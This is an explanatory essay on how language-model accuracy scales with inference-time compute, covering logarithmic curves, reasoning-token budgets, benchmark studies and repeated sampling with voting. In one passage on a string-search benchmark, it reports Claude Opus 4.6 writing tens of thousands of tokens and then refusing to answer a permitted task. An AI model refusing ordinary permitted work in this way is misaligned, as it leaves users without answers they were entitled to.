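# Diminishing returns from inference-time compute in language models, and whether selective knowledge retrieval offsets them

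## How extra computation at answer time is spent and measured

Inference-time compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained language model uses to answer a question, as distinct from the computation used to train it. A developer who wants better answers can train a larger model or let the same model do more computation on each question. The second approach has diminishing returns because accuracy usually rises with more computation, but each further gain usually requires more computation than the last. One proposed remedy is to use only as much computation as each question needs and supply only the kind of knowledge the model lacks.

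### Tokens and reasoning models

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough estimate of 75 English words per 100 tokens. Models differ in how they split the same text, so token counts from two models are only loosely comparable. A model typically writes one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the network, so writing more text takes more computation.

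A model can use more computation on a question by writing more before it answers. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern as question, then reasoning steps, then answer. An ordinary model will often follow this pattern if the user asks for step-by-step reasoning, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning models are trained to follow it without being asked. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) distinguishes these models by their separation of thinking tokens from output and by their use of reinforcement learning in training, where, for example, attempts that end in a correct answer earn a reward. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) were the major early reasoning models.

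Reasoning tokens make up the text a model writes to itself before its final answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says the model uses this text to restate the problem, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. According to OpenAI, an answer can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI's customers do not see these tokens but pay for them as output, so a one-line answer can cost as much as a long essay. Customers can also choose an effort setting, which on some models runs from "none" to "max".

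### Three ways to spend more

The most direct option is sequential scaling, in which the model thinks longer by extending one line of thought. Each step can build on earlier steps, including mistaken ones. This costs more money and also takes longer, since the model generates the tokens one after another.

In parallel scaling, the model makes several separate attempts at the same question, and a rule such as a majority vote or scoring by a second model selects one answer. Coverage is the share of questions that at least one attempt answers correctly, while accuracy is the share for which the selected answer is correct. If three attempts out of ten give the right answer and five agree on the same wrong one, the question counts towards coverage, but a majority vote gets it wrong.

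The third option is to consult something outside the model, such as a document collection, a search engine or a calculator. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this option separately because more internal computation cannot by itself supply evidence the model does not have. Many systems mix all three options. Under the survey's definition, the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) stay the same in all three while the budget varies.

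People measure inference-time compute in tokens, samples, arithmetic operations or money, and the choice matters because ten parallel attempts may take no longer than one but cost about ten times as much. A cap on compute is a weaker measure than any of these. *ReasonLab* (2026), a framework for comparing prompting techniques, notes that raising a cap the model never approaches cannot be expected to change anything, so reporting the cap without the tokens spent is nearly useless.

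### The logarithmic law

Over a middle range of spending, accuracy often follows a simple formula:

Acc = a · ln(C) + b

Here C is the compute spent per question, ln is the natural logarithm, a sets how steeply accuracy rises, and b is the accuracy at one unit of compute. *MedCoG* (Zhao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for medical questions, with C in dollars. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) says accuracy on mathematics questions improves "logarithmically" with the number of thinking tokens. The curve OpenAI published with o1 is the best-known example of this pattern.

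Every doubling of compute adds the same amount, a · ln(2), because ln(2C) equals ln(C) + ln(2). For example, suppose a hypothetical model gains 5 points per doubling (so a is about 7.2) and answers 50% of questions correctly at one cent each. It reaches 55% at two cents, 60% at four, 65% at eight and 70% at sixteen. The full 20-point gain takes 16 times the compute. The first five points cost one extra cent per question, and the last five cost eight.

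At 2 points per doubling of compute instead of 5, a 20-point rise takes ten doublings instead of four, or 1,024 times the compute instead of 16.

The formula also shows the effect of a method that halves the compute needed to reach every level of accuracy. On the invented curve, the method adds 5 points once at any given amount of compute. This shifts the curve but leaves its slope unchanged, so the next 5 points still require twice the compute. Making the curve steeper, or raising the level at which it finally flattens, would be a stronger result. The phrase "mitigates diminishing returns" can refer to any of these three results.

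### Four meanings of "diminishing returns"

The phrase is used just as loosely, for at least four different curves. The invented accuracies below show how much these curves differ.

| What happens | 1× compute | 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains per doubling | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Shrinking gains per doubling | 50% | 58% | 63% | 66% | 68% |
| Plateau | 50% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
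| Decline | 50% | 60% | 65% | 62% | 57% |

The top row is the logarithmic law. Returns diminish there for each extra cent, but not for each doubling, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, reasons from a logarithmic relationship to the conclusion that doubling test-time compute brings diminishing gains. On a pure logarithmic curve it does not. (The guide puts its logarithms inside an unspecified outer function, and if that function flattens, the conclusion can be rescued.)

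If each doubling of compute brings the same gain, spending more makes sense whenever a right answer is valuable enough. If accuracy plateaus, extra spending achieves nothing, and if accuracy falls, stopping early saves money and gives better answers. Niu and colleagues similarly distinguish saturation, where further attempts mostly repeat earlier ones, from instability, where extra steps add noise or carry an early mistake forward.

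A plateau is also hard to establish. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that, with parallel methods, each newly solved problem often takes exponentially more compute once the easy ones are solved, so the performance curve flattens within any practical budget. The axis scale can also make steady progress look like a plateau, because a logarithmic curve flattens on a linear compute axis but is straight on one where each step doubles the compute.

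### Why scores flatten at the top

Some flattening would occur however well the model did, because scores cannot exceed 100%. At a steady five points per doubling, the invented model would rise from 50% to 100% after ten doublings and to 105% after an eleventh, so its gains must shrink by then.

The usual way to model this is an S-shaped curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that a score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a test's difficulty, through a function that stays between 0% and 100%. In the standard version of that function, a model that starts at 50% and gains ability in equal steps scores 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so its gains shrink from 23 points to 3. Its error rate, however, falls by about half or more at each step, from 50% to 27%, 12%, 5% and 2%.

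The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be below 100%, for example because some questions have wrong answer keys. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) therefore uses the best score any model has reached in place of that maximum.

A model's score can level off even if its ability is still improving. Two pupils who get full marks on an arithmetic test may differ greatly in mathematical ability, but *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) points out that no scoring formula can distinguish examinees whose answers are identical. The obvious remedy is to use harder questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes results on easy and hard questions comparable by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses it to measure models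 on the questions left over from a saturated test. A test's ceiling can explain a curve that levels off near the maximum score, but not one that levels off at 60% on a test where other models reach 90%.

### Ceilings that belong to the model

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, offer a formula that has room for one. They treat accuracy as a function of g, the number of tokens a model has left for thinking:

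accuracy = p_max · g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

The ceiling p_max is the accuracy with unlimited room, g₀ is the room at which the model reaches half of that ceiling, and κ sets how sharply accuracy rises. Suppose p_max is 80%, g₀ is 1,000 tokens and κ is 2. Then 250 tokens give about 5%, and successive doublings give 16%, 40%, 64%, 75% and 79%. The gains per doubling are 11, 24, 24, 11 and 4 points. The same curve shows growing gains, then equal gains, then shrinking gains as it nearly levels off, so the result an experimenter reports depends on which part of the curve the experiment covered. The formula assumes that more room never reduces accuracy, so it cannot represent a decline.

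In this example, the model cannot answer a fifth of the questions, however long it reasons. A failure is compute-limited if the model has the information it needs but has not yet extracted or used it, as with a long multiplication cut off halfway. It is information-limited if that information is missing, as with a question about a drug approved after the model's training ended. Longer reasoning can fix a compute-limited failure, but when information is missing it can only produce a more elaborate guess.

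### Kinds of knowledge, and how a model gets them

What is missing need not be a fact. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge, a division with roots in psychology.

Factual knowledge is knowing that something is true, such as that the antibiotic clarithromycin can raise the level of the cholesterol drug simvastatin in the blood to a dangerous degree. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to solve a kind of problem. For example, one can prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n by splitting the proof into two easy cases, n even and n odd. Episodic knowledge is a record of earlier solved cases, such as the file of a past patient with similar symptoms and the reasoning that led to the diagnosis.

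A model may hold knowledge in its weights, which is called parametric knowledge. Otherwise, the system can retrieve it from an outside store. In a common design, software turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with the list for each item in the store, and copies the closest few items into the model's input for it to read along with the question.

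Retrieved passages leave a model fewer tokens for thinking when both share a context window. For a window of W tokens, Nguyen and colleagues write the number left for thinking as g = W − H − c, where H is the number of tokens the model must read and c is a small overhead. They developed this formula for groups of models that read each other's messages, but it applies equally well to retrieved passages. With a window of 8,000 tokens, a question of 500 and an overhead of 100, the model has 7,400 tokens for thinking. Three passages of 1,500 tokens each cut this to 2,900, and accuracy on the S-curve above drops from about 79% to about 71%. The passages would have to raise the curve's ceiling from 80% to about 88% to offset this drop. With a much larger window, the lost tokens hardly matter for thinking, but they still cost money, and irrelevant passages can still mislead the model.

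This has led to interest in routers, which decide how much thinking to allow or which source of knowledge to use for each question. If half the questions need one cent of thinking and the other half need sixteen, a perfect router spends 8.5 cents on average, while a uniform policy spends sixteen. On the invented logarithmic curve, that saving is worth about four and a half points. Real routers make mistakes, and Niu and colleagues warn that a poor estimate of difficulty may lead the system to waste computation on easy questions and stop too early on hard ones.

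Researchers often set an upper bound with an oracle, an idealised router that picks an option that turns out right whenever there is one. These bounds are optimistic because the oracle in effect uses the answer key, so lucky guesses count as successes. For example, five independent random guesses at a four-choice question include the right answer 76% of the time.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

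Almost any extra spending tends to raise accuracy, so a remedy for diminishing returns will often look good simply because it spends more. Suppose a plain model scores 60% at four cents per question and 70% at sixteen cents, while a retrieval system scores 68% at sixteen cents. The retrieval system is 2 points worse at equal cost, but it appears 8 points better if its developers compare it with the plain model at four cents.

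A compute-matched comparison removes this illusion by giving the method and its baseline the same amount of inference compute, and all of that compute has to be counted. *CoT2-Meta* (2026), which steers a model's reasoning as it unfolds, includes in its budget the calls that check, repair and control the reasoning as well as those that generate it. For a retrieval system, the count should also include the tokens of the passages it reads and the compute used by the router. Building the store happens before any question arrives, so it is not inference compute, but if the system answers few questions, building the store could take more compute than retrieval saves at answer time.

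## Accuracy against compute in reasoning models, from o1 to 2026

### The o1 chart

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, includes two scatter plots of the model's accuracy on AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. One plots accuracy against the compute used in training, and the other against the compute used in answering. Accuracy is pass@1, the share of problems that a single attempt gets right. The compute axes are logarithmic and have no numbers. In both plots, the points lie close to a rising straight line.

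On the plot of accuracy against compute used for answering, accuracy rises from roughly 20% to roughly 80% as compute grows about a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings. Each doubling therefore adds about nine points. Under this logarithmic law, the last nine points in this range take about fifty times as much additional compute as the first nine.

OpenAI also let o1 make many attempts at each problem at its longest thinking setting. On the 2024 exam, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% with a majority vote among 64. (GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training, averaged 12%.) Sixty-four attempts are six doublings of compute, so voting added only about 1.5 points per doubling, compared with nine for longer thinking. Part of that gap arises because scores can't exceed 100%, but comparing odds corrects for much of this. Longer thinking raised the odds of a right answer from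 1:4 to 4:1, or by about 50% per doubling, while voting raised them from 2.9:1 to 5:1, or by about 9% per doubling. The straight line therefore describes longer thinking over a certain range, and other ways of using the same compute can do much worse.

### Ord's objection, and what happened to prices

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that a straight line on a chart of accuracy against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, shows nearly the opposite of healthy progress. It means that compute must grow exponentially to keep accuracy rising at a steady rate. Most readers are more familiar with charts that have a logarithmic vertical axis, such as the chart of Moore's law, on which a straight line means exponential growth. Ord calls the straight line on a logarithmic horizontal axis "the characteristic signature of brute force",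 because the resources required often grow exponentially when someone tries the same basic approach over and over.

For comparison, Ord used the curves from *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study in which models tried each problem up to thousands of times and only the best answer counted. Those curves are also nearly straight between about 20% and 80%, so we can't tell from the shape of o1's curve whether it reflects good reasoning or many tries. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, and grants that refined methods can also need exponentially more compute.

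Ord's sharper example is o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model after o1, on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. The top score rose from 32% for o1 to 88% for o3 within months. But the high-compute version of o3 used more than a thousand times as much compute as the low-compute version of o1, and cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person does for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 on the benchmark. It published no results for the two models at the same cost, so a compute-matched comparison was impossible. Ord estimated that the compute cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap equals about five years of progress (4⁵ = 1,024).

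In hindsight, fourfold looks far too slow. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tracked the cost of reaching fixed scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, and found that it fell by a median of 73-fold a year. The estimate is shaky, because two other ways of averaging his data give 27-fold and 32,000-fold. Prices also reflect more than compute. Even at 27-fold a year, though, a thousandfold gap closes in about two years.

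Accuracy still rises with the logarithm of compute after the 73-fold fall in cost. The fall is equivalent to about six doublings of compute, but it shifts the curve without changing its slope. Ord regards such a shift as modest progress. He gives alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip lines of play that cannot affect the result, as an example of something better. It halves the exponent in the cost, which doubles the slope on a chart like o1's. A change in slope is a fair standard for judging a method, but six free doublings a year matter a great deal to anyone paying for the compute.

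### The Microsoft study

AIME is a narrow basis for any general claim. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) tested nine models on eight kinds of task. Five were reasoning models (o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking) and four were conventional ones (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The tasks covered two sets of competition mathematics, graduate-level science, calendar planning, mazes, spatial maps and two search problems. Of the search problems, 3SAT requires true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, and the travelling salesman problem requires the shortest route through a set of points.

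Training for longer reasoning helped on every task, but unevenly. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues report in *Eureka Inference-Time Scaling Insights*, a shorter account of the same study, that the advantage in mathematics often exceeded 50 points. On the science questions, all the reasoning models scored above 90% in physics but did worse in chemistry and biology, where they used more tokens.

The advantage also shrank as problems got harder. The travelling salesman problems ranged from 6 points to 13, which raises the number of possible routes from 60 to about 240 million (if distances are the same in both directions). Token use stopped growing at about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, while accuracy fell quickly even for the best models. On calendar planning, token use kept growing with difficulty, and accuracy held up better.

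The study describes this pattern as diminishing returns with task complexity. The four meanings of the term in the previous section all concern what happens as compute rises on the same questions, whereas here the questions get harder. A model that does badly on 13-point routes might still gain a lot from more compute if it currently stops too early. The levelling-off in token use makes this plausible, and later experiments on puzzles of graded difficulty test it more directly.

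In a smaller experiment, the team varied compute on fixed questions. GPT-4o made up to 256 parallel attempts per problem, or up to 32 in sequence with feedback, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. On AIME 2025, each doubling of the number of calls raised the share solved by the same amount. On easy travelling salesman problems, the share rose from 42% to 95%, almost level with o1, but on hard ones it did not rise significantly. All of these figures measure coverage, which requires a checker that knows the answers, so a practical system would do worse. The plateau on hard problems reflects GPT-4o's limits more than the task's difficulty, since o1 kept improving on the 13-point problems.

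One finding from the study is easy to over-read. For the same model, longer answers were on average less accurate than shorter ones. This does not show that extra thinking lowers accuracy, because hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. To show a decline, an experimenter has to change the budget while keeping the question the same. Comparisons between models are no better a guide. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within about three points of each other on AIME 2025 although one used several times as many tokens. (The paper and the shorter account disagree about which one.)

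### Budgets of millions of tokens

The Microsoft team allowed most of the reasoning models it tested between about 33,000 and 66,000 tokens per answer. Models that run code, check the result and try again can use far more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) is by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave six Claude and GPT models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when their earlier work grew too long, a summary replaced it. In half the runs, the model was told whether each submission was correct.

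The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the one in the study. The last column shows the average gain divided by the number of doublings between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64K | 5M | 11.9 | 1.9 |
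| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16K | 10M | 0.3 | 0.03 |

HealthBench results plateaued, with almost no improvement over nine doublings of the budget, and SWE-Bench Pro results nearly did. McFadyen and colleagues group TerminalBench with SWE-Bench Pro as having little headroom beyond the usual budget, but the last column suggests otherwise for TerminalBench. Its extra budget was less than half a doubling, and all six models were still improving when it ran out.

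Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam kept rising beyond the benchmarks' usual budgets, but an average over the whole range doesn't show whether the gain per doubling stayed the same or shrank. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off before 5 million tokens when they received no feedback. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models (Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5) levelled off earlier, while the later ones mostly kept improving. The FrontierMath result is based on 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems. In separate cybersecurity tests with a budget of 50 million tokens, all ten models were still improving at the limit, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026.

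These curves cannot fall, because the study counts a problem as solved from the first correct submission onwards, whatever the model submits later. When the team scored only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, results were lower on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models replaced good answers with worse ones, so its plateau may hide a decline. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether it was right and 8.3 when it was not. Users who don't know the answer can't give that feedback, so they should expect a gain closer to the smaller figure.

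### Paying more for the same task, or for a larger one

Spending on inference can rise because models are doing larger tasks, even if returns are not diminishing. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes this point partly in reply to Ord. Suppose a person charges $60 an hour and a model does a one-hour job for $6. If the model later does a ten-hour job for $60, it still costs a tenth of what the person would charge. If it instead needs $60 to do the one-hour job, it costs as much as the person. Redwood uses the term "inference scaling" only when the cost rises as a fraction of the human cost.

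According to Redwood, a model's costs grow roughly in proportion to task length up to some point, after which additional compute helps less and less. Better models extend the range of task lengths over which costs stay proportional. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from extending this range, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts illustrate the idea with made-up data, so they are not evidence that this happened.

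AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed for a task grew with the time a skilled person would take. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

This suggests an explanation for the logarithmic law. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks that require from 1,000 to about a million tokens, and each doubling of the token budget makes ten more tasks solvable. Accuracy then rises by ten points per doubling, although each task goes from unsolved to solved at a single threshold. In this example, the straight line reflects the mix of task sizes in the benchmark and is little evidence of how thinking longer improves an answer.

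It is less clear whether token use stays proportional to human time. AISI fits a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, where 1 means strict proportionality. But it also gives a rough guide of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which rises much faster than human time. Results for a single model also fall short of proportionality. Raising one recent model's cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks it could complete at an 80% success rate from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The cap rose twentyfold and task length sixfold, so the cap per human minute roughly tripled, though actual token use may have risen less. On average, each doubling of the cap lengthened the manageable task by about half. Returns per token therefore diminish on this measure too, but much more slowly than a benchmark score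 suggests.

Ord's o3 example survives Redwood's distinction. The puzzles stayed the same, and o3 cost a thousand times as much as a person.

### Compute beyond what training used

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) makes the strongest case against treating plateaus as permanent. Suppose a model could write at most 100,000 reasoning tokens per task during reinforcement learning. It might improve with longer thinking up to 100,000 tokens and then stop, or it might still be improving at a million. Tillman calls the second behaviour compute extrapolation. He sets the boundary where extrapolation begins at N, chosen so that 99% of the training compute goes to tasks that use no more than N each. This keeps one unusually long training task from shifting the boundary.

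He then describes the extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier part of the curve predicts. If f is the curve fitted below N, the slope p at compute C satisfies

performance(C) = f(N) + p · [f(C) − f(N)]

For example, suppose a model scores 60% at N and had been gaining five points per doubling, so the old curve predicts 70% at 4N. If the model scores 65% instead, its slope at 4N is 0.5. If it stops improving at 20N, its ceiling is 20. When the old curve is logarithmic, a slope that stays at 1 means equal gains per doubling continue, a slope that falls steadily towards 0 means the gains shrink, and a slope of 0 just past N means accuracy plateaus at the training limit.

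Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had such a plateau. He thinks the labs began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before his November 2026 essay, and perhaps only in some domains. He expects high ceilings where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics and cybersecurity, and perhaps no absolute ceiling in many cases. If he is right, many of the recorded plateaus reflect early training methods.

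The public curves fit this explanation. Later models kept improving on FrontierMath where older ones had stopped, and AISI mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, making progress that earlier models could not. But a lab could get the same curves by allowing more compute per task in training, which would raise N, so the model would not be extrapolating. Labs do not generally publish N, and Tillman accepts that outsiders mostly cannot tell the two cases apart. There is good evidence that useful budgets have grown, but much less that they now exceed the budgets used in training.

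### Trading training compute for inference compute

Once a model has reached its plateau, its developer can still train a better one. Ruiloba Portilla used published benchmark results to estimate how many more tokens models need when they are trained with less compute. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the science test in the Microsoft study, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens. Models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. He gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, which does not match his token counts. The increase in arithmetic operations is probably smaller than the increase in tokens, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use fewer operations per token.

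In every half-year of model releases he examined, scores levelled off as token use grew, and in most periods the highest score did not come at the highest token use. However, each point on his curves averages the ten best models in a band of token use, so different models make up different parts of the curve. A dip may only mean that some weaker models use a lot of tokens.

Ord's comparison of two OpenAI models released on the same day is cleaner. He compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which had nine times the training compute, at low, medium and high effort settings. The larger model gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, which tests tool use in conversation. Training can thus make the curve steeper, the kind of improvement Ord wanted to see, but only on some tasks.

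In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family on four classes of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. At a fixed model size, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problem grew. Larger models handled larger problems, but the improvement was less than proportional to model size, and they did not need systematically fewer tokens.

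### More tokens on a simple search

In some tasks, a small change to the question matters more than a large change in the compute budget. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings and asked them to find the one run of five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order. A few lines of code would solve this, but the models had to do it by reading and reasoning.

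GPT-5.4 found the run 2% of the time with reasoning switched off. At high reasoning effort, it scored 62% with a limit of 16,000 output tokens and 92% with a limit of 128,000, a gain of 30 points over three doublings of the limit. Two endpoints are not enough to tell whether the gains were equal or shrinking, but accuracy clearly did not plateau early. On an easier task, checking whether single words contained certain letters, GPT-5.4 scored 96% without reasoning and 95% with it, so extra compute had little room to improve accuracy.

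Accuracy was much lower on the harder variants. At 16,000 tokens, it was 12% when the model had to find the longest ordered run without knowing its length, and 0% when Jain and Velingker scattered eight decoys through the list, each in order except for one swapped pair. Shorter strings, which fitted 60,000 words into a prompt of the same token length, cut accuracy from 92% to 10% even at the 128,000-token limit. More output tokens improved accuracy on the variants too, but it remained below accuracy on the original task at every tested budget. This gap does not show that the variants had reached a plateau.

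Hitting the token limit was the main cause of failure across models, though a larger budget did not always help. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a limit of 64,000 tokens on five questions where it had run out at 16,000. On some it ran out again, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

These failures are compute-limited, since the prompt contains everything the model needs. Yet the largest improvement on the decoy task came from rearranging the list. When Jain and Velingker put the same eight decoys next to the target instead of scattering them, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 0% to 70% with the same 16,000-token limit. They suspect the cluster stands out from the random words around it, so the model can find the right region quickly and spend its reasoning there.

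## What repeated sampling gains and where it stops

Repeated sampling is the simplest form of parallel scaling. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models try each problem up to 10,000 times with the same prompt. The attempts differed because the models picked each token partly at random. Most later work on repeated sampling starts from this experiment, and Ord used it to illustrate brute force.

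### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

The experiment covered grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder math problems (MATH), theorems to prove in the proof-checking language Lean (MiniF2F), competitive programming (CodeContests) and real bug reports from software projects (SWE-bench Lite). Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a long session of reading and editing code.

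Coverage rose smoothly on all five. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, at a time when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. That is about 5 points per doubling of attempts over eight doublings. The gain per doubling fell slightly, from 5.9 points over the first five attempts to 4.7 after that.

Several attempts with a cheap model could also beat one attempt with an expensive one. Five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

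Repeated sampling helps only on problems the model can already solve some of the time. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000 attempts per problem, but no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem at any number of samples tested.

The software results also overstate how well repeated sampling works in practice, because a programmer fixing a new bug would not normally have the benchmark's tests to identify the correct attempt.

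### Coverage on one question and on many

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take a test with just three questions, for which p is 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01.

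| Attempts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% | 58% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each row uses ten times as many attempts as the one above it, but the gains shrink from 38 points to 30 and then 12 because the easier questions have less room to improve. After 10 attempts, the first question can add almost nothing more to the average, and after 100, only the hardest question can still raise it.

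On a single question, each further attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by the same factor, 1 − p, so failure shrinks exponentially. Brown and colleagues found a much slower pattern over whole tests. If c is the average coverage, their curves mostly fit

−ln(c) ≈ a · k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants for a given model and test. When coverage is high, −ln(c) is close to the share of questions still unsolved. This share then falls by a constant factor with each doubling of k, whereas on a single question it would fall by a constant factor with each extra attempt.

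*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained how exponential declines on individual questions average out to a power law. The simplest case is a test on which every value of p, the chance of solving a question in one attempt, is equally common between 0 and 1. The average share of questions still unsolved after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). That gives 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. After 100 attempts, more than 99% of the remaining failures come from questions with p below 0.05. The failure rate on each of these questions still falls exponentially, but so slowly that the average across all questions falls only as a power law.

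More generally, if the density of questions near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions. The equal spread above has b = 1. A test with more very hard questions might have b = 0.5, and halving its unsolved share would take four times as many attempts. This matches the data for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, where the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and as a power law on average.

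The shape of a coverage curve depends mostly on how difficulty is distributed across the test, much as a mix of task sizes can produce a logarithmic curve for longer thinking. A developer can therefore forecast the curve from the distribution of single-attempt success rates. On synthetic data, this method reached the same accuracy as fitting the curve directly, using 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute.

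The analysis so far assumes that p is fixed. A system could instead change the prompt between attempts, as Reasoning Memory does by sampling under different retrieved procedures. This could raise p on questions where repeating the same prompt has very little chance of success.

### Voting settles on the most common answer

Majority voting turns coverage into accuracy with the least compute. It works when the model's most common answer is correct; otherwise, more samples can't help.

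Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other wrong answers the rest of the time. After 16 attempts, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is right) is 99.7%, but as the number of votes grows, the most common wrong answer becomes almost certain to win. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with K votes, A possible answers and a lead of γ for the most common answer over the runner-up, the vote returns the most common answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1) · e^(−Kγ²/2). For ten possible answers and a lead of 10 percentage points, 1,000 votes guarantee a probability of about 94%.

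If a model gives the correct answer in 30% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%, a vote over many attempts will almost always be wrong. If the two shares were swapped, the vote would almost always be right. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, single attempts would score 35% on average and a very large vote would score 50%. More sampling would not raise the score past 50%.

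Brown and colleagues saw this plateau on 128 MATH problems. As Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 attempts per problem to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, or all but two problems. To choose a final answer from the attempts, they tried majority voting and two methods that used a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers. The best accuracy among the three methods rose from 40.5% to 41.4%, about one more problem with a hundred times the compute.

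Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's correct GSM8K answers and judged the reasoning valid in 96. (Three of the other nine belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key.) This suggests that the high coverage on GSM8K was not mostly lucky guessing, which would leave little for a selector to find. But GSM8K is the easier set, and they did not make the same check on Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH. I expect luck to matter more there, since many of the answers are small whole numbers.

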